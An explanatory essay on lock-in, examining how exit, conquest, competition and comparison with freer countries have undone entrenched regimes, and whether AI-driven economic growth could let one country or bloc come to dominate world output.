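# Local and global lock-in: how exit and outside competition undo entrenched orders, and whether AI could end that

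## What lock-in means and when a local case counts

Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society, such as a constitution, a religion, a technical standard, or the identity of the people in charge. Local lock-in is confined to one country, firm, region or community, while others remain free to differ. Under global lock-in, no powerful actor anywhere is likely to adopt values or institutions from outside a narrow set. Writers on the very long-term future mostly worry about global lock-in. But nearly all historical examples of entrenched orders were local, and people disagree about how much a local case can matter to civilization as a whole.

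The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because typewriters had it, manufacturers kept building it because typists knew it, and most of the English-speaking world still uses it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts how the economist Brian Arthur showed that early chance events can lock in a system's whole later course, and how Douglass North, also an economist, applied the idea to institutions and argued that high transaction costs (roughly, the cost of negotiating and enforcing a change) keep inefficient arrangements in place.

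Some people doubt that QWERTY is worse than its rivals, but a feature can be locked in even if it is good. A reader of *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions from the nonprofit Formation Research, cited a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for market participants who stuck with an inferior product and found none. That is a fair objection to using the keyboard as proof that markets fail, but not to calling it locked in. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls lock-in scary by default but allows that permanent protection of human rights might be welcome.

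Scale affects lock-in even for keyboards. An office that had settled on an uncommon layout would face pressure to switch every time it hired a typist or bought a machine. There is no such pressure on a layout that everybody uses, because nobody arrives from outside with different habits.

### Competing definitions

The philosopher William MacAskill says the best definition of lock-in he knows of comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Forethought is a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Under this definition, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours. This observer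 knows far more than we do but still has to treat the weather and the DNA of future people as random.

Under this definition, a locked-in world can still change. Extinction counts as lock-in, and so does permanent disunity, in which many independent groups spread through space in different directions and worldwide coordination becomes impossible for good.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then single out global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values; afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in need not last forever. A few million years is enough if it makes a real difference to how good the future is. The definition also doesn't require a single ruler, so a hundred sovereign states could be in global value lock-in together if all their values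 came from the same small subset. Riedel's earlier notes, as *What is lock-in?* reports them, started instead from a singleton, Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In those notes, a singleton's values are locked in if they never change, and the lock-in is global if it covers all Earth-originating life.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, approaches lock-in through existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord equates losing that potential with becoming locked into a bad set of futures: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a form with little or no value. He says lock-in has happened when key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". His examples are global. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review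 of Books, he described "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's phrase "impossible to change" because applying it requires deciding whose options count and what those options are, which is hard when the relevant beings have been built to dislike certain changes. A secure dictator poses a similar problem. He could liberalize tomorrow, so change is possible, but he never will. I think most people would want to call his country locked in, and a definition based on probability does. The drawback, as those who proposed this definition admit, is that it doesn't distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess from one that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind because it has already thought for a long time.

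In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests that nobody can change the situation, and he thinks that in some of the central cases the people in power could change it but choose not to. He also wants a term that covers societies that keep changing. If either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI, its system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country it was could still matter enormously. His term applies to an effect that could easily not have happened, that should last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. Lock-in is then a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins.

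The term is often used more loosely. Formation Research applies it to any feature that stays stable for a long time, which would include the Great Wall of China. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry reserves it for a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be altered, which raises Ord's difficulty again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses it for a different process, in which feedback between people and language models entrenches confident false beliefs across a population. That could contribute to the kind of lock-in discussed here, but a population can hold a false belief for fifty years without determining anything about the year 10,000.

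### A country with a tenth of the world

Suppose one country fixes its order permanently and keeps a tenth of the world's resources forever, while the societies that hold the rest can still change through argument, revolution and reform.

This is not global value lock-in, because many powerful actors remain and can adopt any values they like. Nor is it one of Ord's catastrophes, since a civilization with nine tenths of its possibilities intact has not lost its potential. It is unclear whether the fate of a tenth is a "key aspect" of the future. The case does meet every part of MacAskill's test. It also fits the general definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give for a single feature, if the feature is how people in that tenth will live.

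The useful name for this is partial lock-in: the permanent hold of one arrangement over a share of the world's people or resources, but not over all of them. How much it matters depends on how value adds up. Let *s* be the share under the fixed order, *q* the value that each unit of resources yields there, and *r* the yield everywhere else. On the simplest view the value of the whole is

V = *sq* + (1 − *s*)*r*.

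If *r* is 1 for the best achievable use and the fixed tenth produces nothing of value, the total is 0.9. If the tenth instead produces misery as efficiently as the rest produces good (*q* = −1), the total is 0.8. For someone who calculates value this way, the certain loss of a tenth is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

MacAskill and Assadi rely on this kind of accounting in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against treating the prevention of existential catastrophe as the only priority. They point out that if different groups divide up the future's resources, its value could fall anywhere between roughly nothing and the best possible, depending on who controls how much. They imagine a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make all future civilization 5% worse. On their numbers, removing the risk this way is the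 wrong choice, because permanently losing 5% of the future's value is worse than a 1% chance of losing all of it.

The simple sum can fail if value has a ceiling, because nine tenths of the world's resources might get close enough to it that losing the last tenth makes little difference. MacAskill and Assadi accept this when the last tenth is merely wasted, but not when it produces active harm, since the harm still counts against the total.

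The phrase "a tenth of the world's resources" has to mean a tenth of what civilization will eventually have. If a country keeps a tenth of the Earth while its neighbours settle other star systems, its share will become negligible, however firmly it holds its territory.

### From one country to civilization

A local case matters for civilization as a whole if it leads to global lock-in or to a partial lock-in of some size. It could do so by four routes. MacAskill describes two of them when discussing countries that use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to enforce a constitution within their own borders. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. He writes that such a country's lock-in could last indefinitely if the country eventually became the global hegemon or could stably keep a share of global power.

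The obvious route is for the country to become the hegemon, which it might do by conquering its rivals or outgrowing them. This outcome is durable because success removes the competition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, observes that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because no other states would be competing with it and AI could help to enforce it.

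Keeping a share requires less of the country and leads to partial lock-in. The country can do this without defeating anyone, as long as it is never defeated itself, but for most of history that has not been feasible. Karnofsky suggests two ways this might change. The major powers could divide the galaxy between them and commit, perhaps enforceably, never to encroach on each other's territory. Or settlements in space could be much easier to defend than to attack, which is known as defence-dominance. In either case, each power could lock in its own part.

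A third route is imitation. The country itself may stay small while its arrangement spreads, because others copy it or because people move to where it prevails. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, extracted in Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, says a culture can gain ground without fighting by attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment, or growing faster in population. The book adds that once every society shared the same values, they would face far less pressure to change. Plenty of things have spread across the world and then gone out of fashion, so imitation leads to lock-in only if no rival example survives and people then stop inventing new ones.

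Finally, the locked-in group might found the next settlements, in which case its timing would matter more than its size at the time. MacAskill and Assadi argue that if star systems are easy to defend, each group's values and system of government would be locked in along with the territory it first acquires. The rule for allocating territory would then matter a great deal. Under "finders keepers", MacAskill notes, whoever is most powerful at the time of settlement keeps that position indefinitely, and an auction would do the same for whoever is richest. The locked-in group could end up controlling a tiny share of the future or nearly all of it.

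A case that takes none of these routes leaves the long-run future of civilization about where it was, but it may still be a catastrophe for the people inside. In less than four years in power, the Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia, purged their own party and killed well over a million people, before a Vietnamese invasion ended their rule. An order that lasts eighty years will have taken up the whole life of most people born under it. Whether a local case is civilizational depends on how far its effects reach, and a case that falls short of that doesn't make its victims matter less.

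### Exit, voice and pressure from outside

Most of the disagreement about local lock-in is about how outsiders affect it, which two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman help to describe. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people who are dissatisfied with a group can either leave it (exit) or try to change it from within by complaint, persuasion, protest or vote (voice). As Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* explains, exit frees the person who leaves from further complicity and can also push the group to reform, because departures signal that something is wrong. Voice is often harder than exit and demands more of the people who use it. It is a sign of oppression when people can use neither.

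People can leave a locked-in village, firm or country if there is somewhere outside it to go. A locked-in world has no outside, unless one counts aliens, as some of this literature does. Even where people can leave, their departure may weaken a regime or relieve it of its critics, and East Germany provides evidence of both.

A place to flee to is one of four kinds of outside pressure:

- Conquest: outsiders remove the order by force. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years.
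- Competition: rivals with better weapons, cheaper goods or a faster-growing economy make it costly to stay the same. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, and took them up again after an American fleet appeared in 1853.
- Comparison: people inside see that others live better, which on Bryan Caplan's account cost Soviet party members their faith in the system.
- Refuge: people who dislike the order can live somewhere else, and can sometimes work against it from there.

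Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who give the first three examples, note that none of these effects would operate in a sufficiently unified world.

Outside pressure matters more as internal sources of change disappear. Karnofsky lists reasons past rulers could not freeze their societies, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters and the difficulty of monitoring everyone. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these. He expects competition between societies to be the hardest to remove, since governments with advanced technology can still attack and threaten each other. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to copy his mind, or train an AGI to imitate it closely, and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. There would be no succession crisis and nobody in a position to stage a coup. MacAskill writes that such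 a regime could persist indefinitely, "absent external interference".

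## The case that outside pressure undoes local lock-in

No totalitarian regime has kept a country locked in for more than a few generations. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is mainly because freer countries existed at the same time. If he is right, local lock-in tends to wear away as long as part of the world stays free, and the danger is a change that leaves no free countries.

Caplan (2008) made this argument in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book on global catastrophic risks. By "totalitarian" he means governments that tried to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and he argues that they could have stayed in power with a small fraction of this brutality. He worries much less about ordinary authoritarian rule, since people have lived under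 it for most of history and still had meaningful lives.

The worst of these regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In a 2005 Econlib post with extracts from the chapter, Caplan asked whether their short duration was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident. If it was luck, future totalitarians could study what went wrong and avoid it.

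### The totalitarian dilemma

Caplan's answer is that totalitarian states faced a dilemma, and faced it only because they had rivals. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it about as firmly as the last one did.
2. Freer countries keep getting richer and better armed, so the regime has to learn from them or fall dangerously behind.
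3. Learning from them means exposing its own rising officials, including possible future leaders, to life outside.
4. Some of those officials see that the other system works better, and lose faith in their own.
5. Sooner or later one of the doubters takes charge and loosens the system or lets it fall.

The regime could avoid steps 3 to 5 by sealing itself off, but it would then fall behind. In a 2018 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Caplan said that totalitarian countries are very uncreative and at best maintain their living standards. Freer countries keep growing and eventually gain a large military advantage. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without that risk.

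The comparison with life abroad can undermine a regime even if it doesn't reach the whole population. Caplan says the regime's real problem in practice is the morale of its inner circle. That helps explain how a state with an enormous army and secret police could collapse without losing a war.

Much of Caplan's evidence for the first step is about Stalin. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors made changes that they would have risked their lives even to suggest while he was alive. Stalin also sponsored research into extending his own life, and Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that he would still be ruling the Soviet Union if it had worked. Caplan (2010) blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted communists such as Gorbachev, who would not kill as many people as keeping power required. He writes that Stalin in the same position would have murdered a few million people, starting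 with active dissidents and eventually including anyone who had ever visited the West. One reader correctly objected that this would not have made the country any richer, but North Korea's rulers have stayed in power without making their country rich.

Some evidence suggests that succession deserves less weight. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. Most dictators lose power some other way before they die of old age. Caplan replies that the average dictator is no Stalin. Of the main totalitarian regimes he discusses (Stalin's, Hitler's, Mao's and Pol Pot's), he thinks only Pol Pot's failed to last as long as its leader. Hitler's regime counts as lasting that long because he killed himself days before Germany surrendered.

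Four cases are few, but they fit the broader claim that outside pressure undoes local lock-in quite well. Foreign armies ended two of the regimes, and the other two softened after their founders died, at a time when richer and freer countries were visible abroad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give an older example, the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies overthrew it.

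### What a world government would take away

Caplan concludes from the dilemma that the great technological danger is anything that helps a regime solve its succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government. He worries in particular that people will unite the world to deal with some other threat, and says they should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". Others think the world needs some unity because of such threats.

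Caplan's estimate, which he repeated in a 2008 post on Econlib, is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. This is an unconditional probability, so it allows for the chance that no world government ever forms. It excludes a world tyranny that falls after three centuries and a permanent tyranny that rules only part of the world. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and says he has never lost sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids will end in totalitarianism.

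In an article on stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours cites this figure alongside its own very uncertain estimate of below 1% over roughly the next century. The two estimates are closer than they look because Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years. If a lasting world tyranny were equally likely to begin in each of the next ten centuries, his figure would come to about half a percent per century.

In a later interview on the Utilitarian Podcast, Caplan said that permanent tyranny is extremely unlikely while the world has many centres of power. He said a world government would raise the risk from "really slight" to at least medium, though he gave no numbers. He also thinks that creating a world government would take a third world war, and that the world would be lucky if it took only three more world wars.

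MacAskill makes the same argument about a global constitution, without assuming that it is totalitarian. A lack of rivals would help a mediocre constitution last just as much as a terrible one.

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin is more concerned with people who want to leave. He objects to a world government because nobody could "vote with their feet" against it. His objection doesn't come from national pride, since he favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world.

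Somin thinks voting with your feet is in some ways better than voting at the ballot box. One ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn much about policy. People choosing where to live get what they choose, so they have a strong reason to learn about it first. In Hirschman's terms, a world government would leave its citizens only voice, which they tend to use less carefully than exit, and they would keep their voice only while the government stayed democratic.

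Somin expects that a world state would also weaken the competition for investment and skilled workers that now limits how badly governments can govern. Governments would also have fewer chances to copy what works elsewhere. He thinks the West's example helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and that democratization in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged it in Latin America. A federal world state might preserve some variety among governments, but Somin notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises.

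Somin concedes that a world state might make it easier to move between regions by removing barriers to migration. But he points out that many governments restrict movement within their own borders. Even if movement were free, changing regions would let people escape regional policies but not the central government.

He also worries about a democratic world government turning into a dictatorship. He writes that if the chance were 1% a year, the risk over a century would add up to 37%. That figure is actually the chance that democracy survives the century. The chance that it falls is about 63%, which makes his point stronger. He considers full totalitarianism much less likely, and even if a world government existed, he would put the chance within a century or two at far less than 50%.

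Immanuel Kant had a similar fear in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result would be a soulless despotism. But Kant expected that despotism to end in anarchy, whereas Caplan and Somin fear it would last. When Kant wrote, orders could take months to reach a distant province, so his reason for expecting a collapse is weaker now. He could still be right that a state with no rivals would decay from within.

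### An illustration with two risks

Some invented numbers help to show how much depends on this. Suppose that each year an entrenched order has a 1% chance of being undone from within and a 2% chance of being undone from without, and that the two risks are independent. Its chance of lasting *n* years is

0.99ⁿ × 0.98ⁿ.

The order's chance of lasting a century comes to about 5%. If it takes over the whole world, the outside risk disappears and the chance rises to about 37%.

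| Yearly risk from within | Yearly risk from without | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | practically zero |
| none | 2% | 13% | practically zero |
| 1% | none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | none | 99% | 90% |

Unification makes the order about seven times as likely to last a century, but the order still almost certainly falls within a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a total yearly risk of falling below one in a million. So unification can't make the order permanent unless the internal causes of change also disappear.

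The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the risks are independent. Caplan's dilemma implies that they aren't, because foreign influence works through the regime's own officials. Part of the 1% would then come from outside pressure, and unification would reduce it. But unification would also weaken the regime in one way. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes hold on to power by making people fear foreign enemies, and Herb Kahler, a reader of his 2005 post, pointed out that a would-be world despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

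Caplan has also explained why dictatorships soften in a way that hardly involves foreigners. In a 2021 discussion on Econlib, he argued that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, but a stable regime attracts cautious and slightly squeamish opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. Gorbachev mostly fits this description. On Caplan's account, he didn't realize how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved the regime, and he was too squeamish for that. Caplan suggests a domestic reason for Deng too, who may have lost his revolutionary faith because the Red Guards crippled his son.

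If careerists replace believers in any stable regime, they would do so in a world government too. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a totalitarian world state run by humans would last for many thousands of years. But we can't tell from the Soviet case how much this replacement matters compared with foreign influence, because Gorbachev's generation had both grown up as careerists and seen the West.

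Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove this protection because AI officials and soldiers, like the copies of Stalin in MacAskill's example, would neither age nor defect. A dominant institution would still have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, establishing a rival power or escaping to unsettled parts of space. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power as separate mechanisms. In this illustration, AGI-enforced institutions would reduce internal risks, and a global concentration of power would reduce external ones.

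### Rivals that exert no pressure

A divided world does not guarantee outside pressure. North Korea has shut out most foreign influence and fallen far behind, which by Caplan's reasoning should put the regime in danger. Its nuclear weapons remove much of that danger, because nobody invades a nuclear power. Caplan gives an 80% chance that Kim Jong-un will rule until he dies, and suggests that the arsenal might make the regime nearly immortal. A regime can therefore escape the dilemma without ruling the world. Isolation has kept North Korea poor, so its lock-in has little effect on civilization as a whole. A much larger nuclear power that did the same could create a sizable partial lock-in.

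George Orwell imagined a more complete failure of outside pressure in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, divide most of the world and fight continuously over the rest, but never invade one another's home territory. Their official philosophies have different names but practically the same content. Each has a semi-divine leader and an economy that exists for war. Ordinary citizens never meet foreigners and are forbidden to learn foreign languages.

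The world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has three sovereign powers and almost no outside pressure. None of them can conquer another, and people who escaped would find the same life on the other side. The rulers need only match their rivals' low level of military technology. The wars even help them by using up surplus goods and keeping the population frightened, so the three states prop each other up, in Orwell's image, like sheaves of corn. This would be global value lock-in without a singleton.

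Caplan said in the 2018 interview that if totalitarianism covered the Earth, most of the reasons for its instability would be gone, whether there was one such government or several, and that it might last for 1,000 or even 10,000 years. So outside pressure depends on having societies that differ, with at least one visibly better to live in, and not just on having several sovereign states.

In another Econlib post, he is less convinced by the details of Orwell's world. He finds the truce after a nuclear war least plausible. It requires leaders who were reckless enough to start the war to become calculating enough to stop just before it destroyed them, and the first to propose a truce would probably be denounced as a traitor. He also doubts Orwell's claim that the superstates avoid conquest because they couldn't absorb foreign populations, since each has already absorbed a huge variety of peoples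 without apparent trouble. If these doubts are right, several totalitarian powers would be less stable than one. That is only mildly reassuring, because the arrangement could end in a nuclear war or in victory for one of the three superstates.

His remaining doubt is a problem for his own theory. Orwell's rulers forbid contact with foreigners because it would dissolve the hatred that morale depends on. Caplan thinks contact would not seriously endanger such a system, and that paranoia better explains the ban. But the totalitarian dilemma depends on contact being dangerous, at least for future leaders. John Alcorn, a reader, suggested a way to reconcile the two. People in Orwell's world would find nothing to envy in foreigners because everyone is equally poor, whereas the Soviet bloc had good reason to fear contact because the West was richer and freer.

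## The case that one country's lock-in can come to bind the world

Outside pressure works only while some outsiders are strong enough to exert it, and they could lose that strength without losing a war. Suppose a country locked in its institutions, left its neighbours alone, and grew until it produced 99% of the world's output. The neighbours would still be sovereign and free to change, but any changes they made would hardly matter to the future of civilization.

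In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. Decisive strategic advantage is Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Davidson calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

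If a country whose order was already locked in gained a decisive strategic advantage, its local lock-in would become close to global, because that order would come to govern nearly all of the world's resources without anything changing inside the country. The advantage isn't lock-in by itself, since a dominant country whose order wasn't fixed could still change it.

### Why the biggest economy might pull away

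In recent history growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into labour. A rich country today can build factories quickly, but new workers take years to grow up. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would raise output again. The growth rate would then keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson's argument depends on AGI greatly speeding up growth, which he acknowledges most economists don't expect.

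He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant. The equation implies that the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Take two economies that start at 60 and 40, with k = 0.01, and suppose that they neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

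| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

By t = 1.5, the smaller economy's output has grown two and a half times, but its share of the total has fallen from 40% to 14%. Shortly after the last row, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit. For the larger economy to approach 99% of world output before reaching that limit, growth would have to become fast enough to double output every couple of years. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology possible might allow output to double in weeks.

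This would undermine a step in Caplan's totalitarian dilemma. Caplan expects closed societies to fall behind because they are uncreative, but in this equation growth depends on size, not freedom. If AI did the research, punishing original thinkers might not slow a country's growth much.

### Trade, supply chains, copying and precedent

The equation treats each country as a self-contained economy. But countries trade, and Davidson accepts that a trading bloc then grows as a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off and everyone else traded freely, its share would fall to 10% by t = 1 under the same equation (with a starting total of 100 and the same k).

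A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore needs more than half of world output before it starts. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give a country that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States now produces about 25% of world output, or a third as much as everyone else combined, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives roughly his figure. China might pass 50% instead if it led in AI, and the United States and its allies together already have.

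The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes work in several countries, including the Netherlands, where ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a dominant country could withstand the disruption. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get terms that preserved its lead. And when output doubles every year or faster, the leader soon recovers what it lost.

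This reply is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the disruption hurts everyone equally. If the leader starts with 60 and keeps a third of that, while the others start with 40 and keep half, both sides end up with 20. Gradual separation avoids most of this problem but gives the others time to prepare.

Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, fairly convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can buy, copy or steal them. That is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model on sale, and they can reverse-engineer robots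 and chips.

He also gives a reason to expect diffusion by default. Suppose American companies have superhuman AI. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere, so the companies would make the most money by selling their AI's services abroad. An American system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the contract, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

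A government could forbid such sales, but that would make its own country poorer in order to make others poorer still. American companies would resist, and many Americans would object to shutting out fellow democracies. Davidson sees two situations in which a country might do it anyway. In one, a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run both the government and the economy. In the other, the United States and its allies extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or China leads a bloc that does the same to them.

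The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson isn't persuaded, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

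He concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output because of trade, and a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself because of diffusion. He is still unsure whether diffusion would stop a country or bloc from passing 90%. Even if one did, its lead would be temporary, since the others would catch up once it ran out of things to discover, unless it had taken most of the resources in space by then.

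Davidson deliberately leaves out war. This matters because a nuclear power that saw its share of world output shrink would have a reason to threaten the leader while it still could. It might also survive being outgrown, as North Korea has. The leader's order would then govern nearly all of the world's output but not every country.

### A model of leads that grow

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, includes diffusion as one of the forces in a formal model. Tobias Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. The term refers to the leader's capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to.

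The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware available to run it. When investment responds slowly, the model also tracks a gap in other capital. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use generates experience that improves the AI. Together, better AI and wider use raise income, which pays for more hardware.

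With plentiful hardware, and once any initial head start has faded, two equations describe the gap in quality (*x*) and the gap in use (*z*), both measured in logarithms:

- rate of change of *x* = λₓ*x* + β*z*
- rate of change of *z* = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*

Each λ describes how its gap would change by itself. If λₓ is negative, the follower catches up through copying and its own research. If it is positive, better AI speeds up the creation of still better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion. The other two terms connect the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

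The lead fades only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and the catch-up product, λₓλ_z, is greater than the feedback product, βρ. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The catch-up product is 0.0625 and the feedback product is 0.005, so the two sides converge. In another, both λs are −0.2, so either gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The feedback product is then 0.81 and the catch-up product is 0.04, so the lead grows. A country could therefore pull away even if its rivals were steadily copying it and its AI wasn't improving itself.

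A hardware shortage usually slows this down, because the leader can't run more AI than its chips allow. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips faster than the follower can, the shortage protects its lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The runs fell into two regimes, one in which the lead faded and one in which it grew. He focused on runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. If their populations were equal, the leader would then produce about 99% of their combined output.

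| Length of head start | Investment response | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead fades, but it makes extreme outcomes more common. In the middle group of runs, the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

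These percentages depend on the range chosen for λₓ, so they shouldn't be read as odds. Sytsma draws λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs have a positive value, which in this model guarantees that the lead grows. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 in which the lead reached 100-fold. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative value, only 82, or about 5%, got there. Whether the lead gets that large therefore depends mostly on whether λₓ is positive, which the simulations can't determine. The top of the range comes partly from an assumption that rivals can't copy a quarter of the leader's gain from automated research. If they could copy almost all of it, runaway leads would be far less common.

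Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower resists once the leader is five times as rich. His stronger policy restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new infrastructure. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, though that figure rests on only about eighty runs, and in 12% of cases with one. A milder policy, which discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI, prevented the gap in 19% of cases without an intelligence explosion and 1% with one.

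Acting earlier generally worked better. When AI was improving itself, the strongest restrictions prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower imposed them early, and that share fell quickly as the follower waited. Without an intelligence explosion, timing mattered less for strong restrictions. Sytsma concludes that a follower who waits for proof of a runaway lead may be too late to act. But these policies work only if the follower can cut off the leader's supplies, and at present the United States, whose companies are ahead, is the one restricting China's access to chips.

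The main version of the model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that developers never lose control of it. The model doesn't explicitly include trade or new alliances. It also assumes that catching up never gets easier as the gap widens, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap.

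### How fast AI capabilities spread now

Both arguments depend on how quickly followers can copy leaders. There is some current evidence on this, much of it about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, meaning that a closed model had first reached the same score on an index of AI progress 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

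Other measures give somewhat different results. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests more easily, so those tests may understate the lag.

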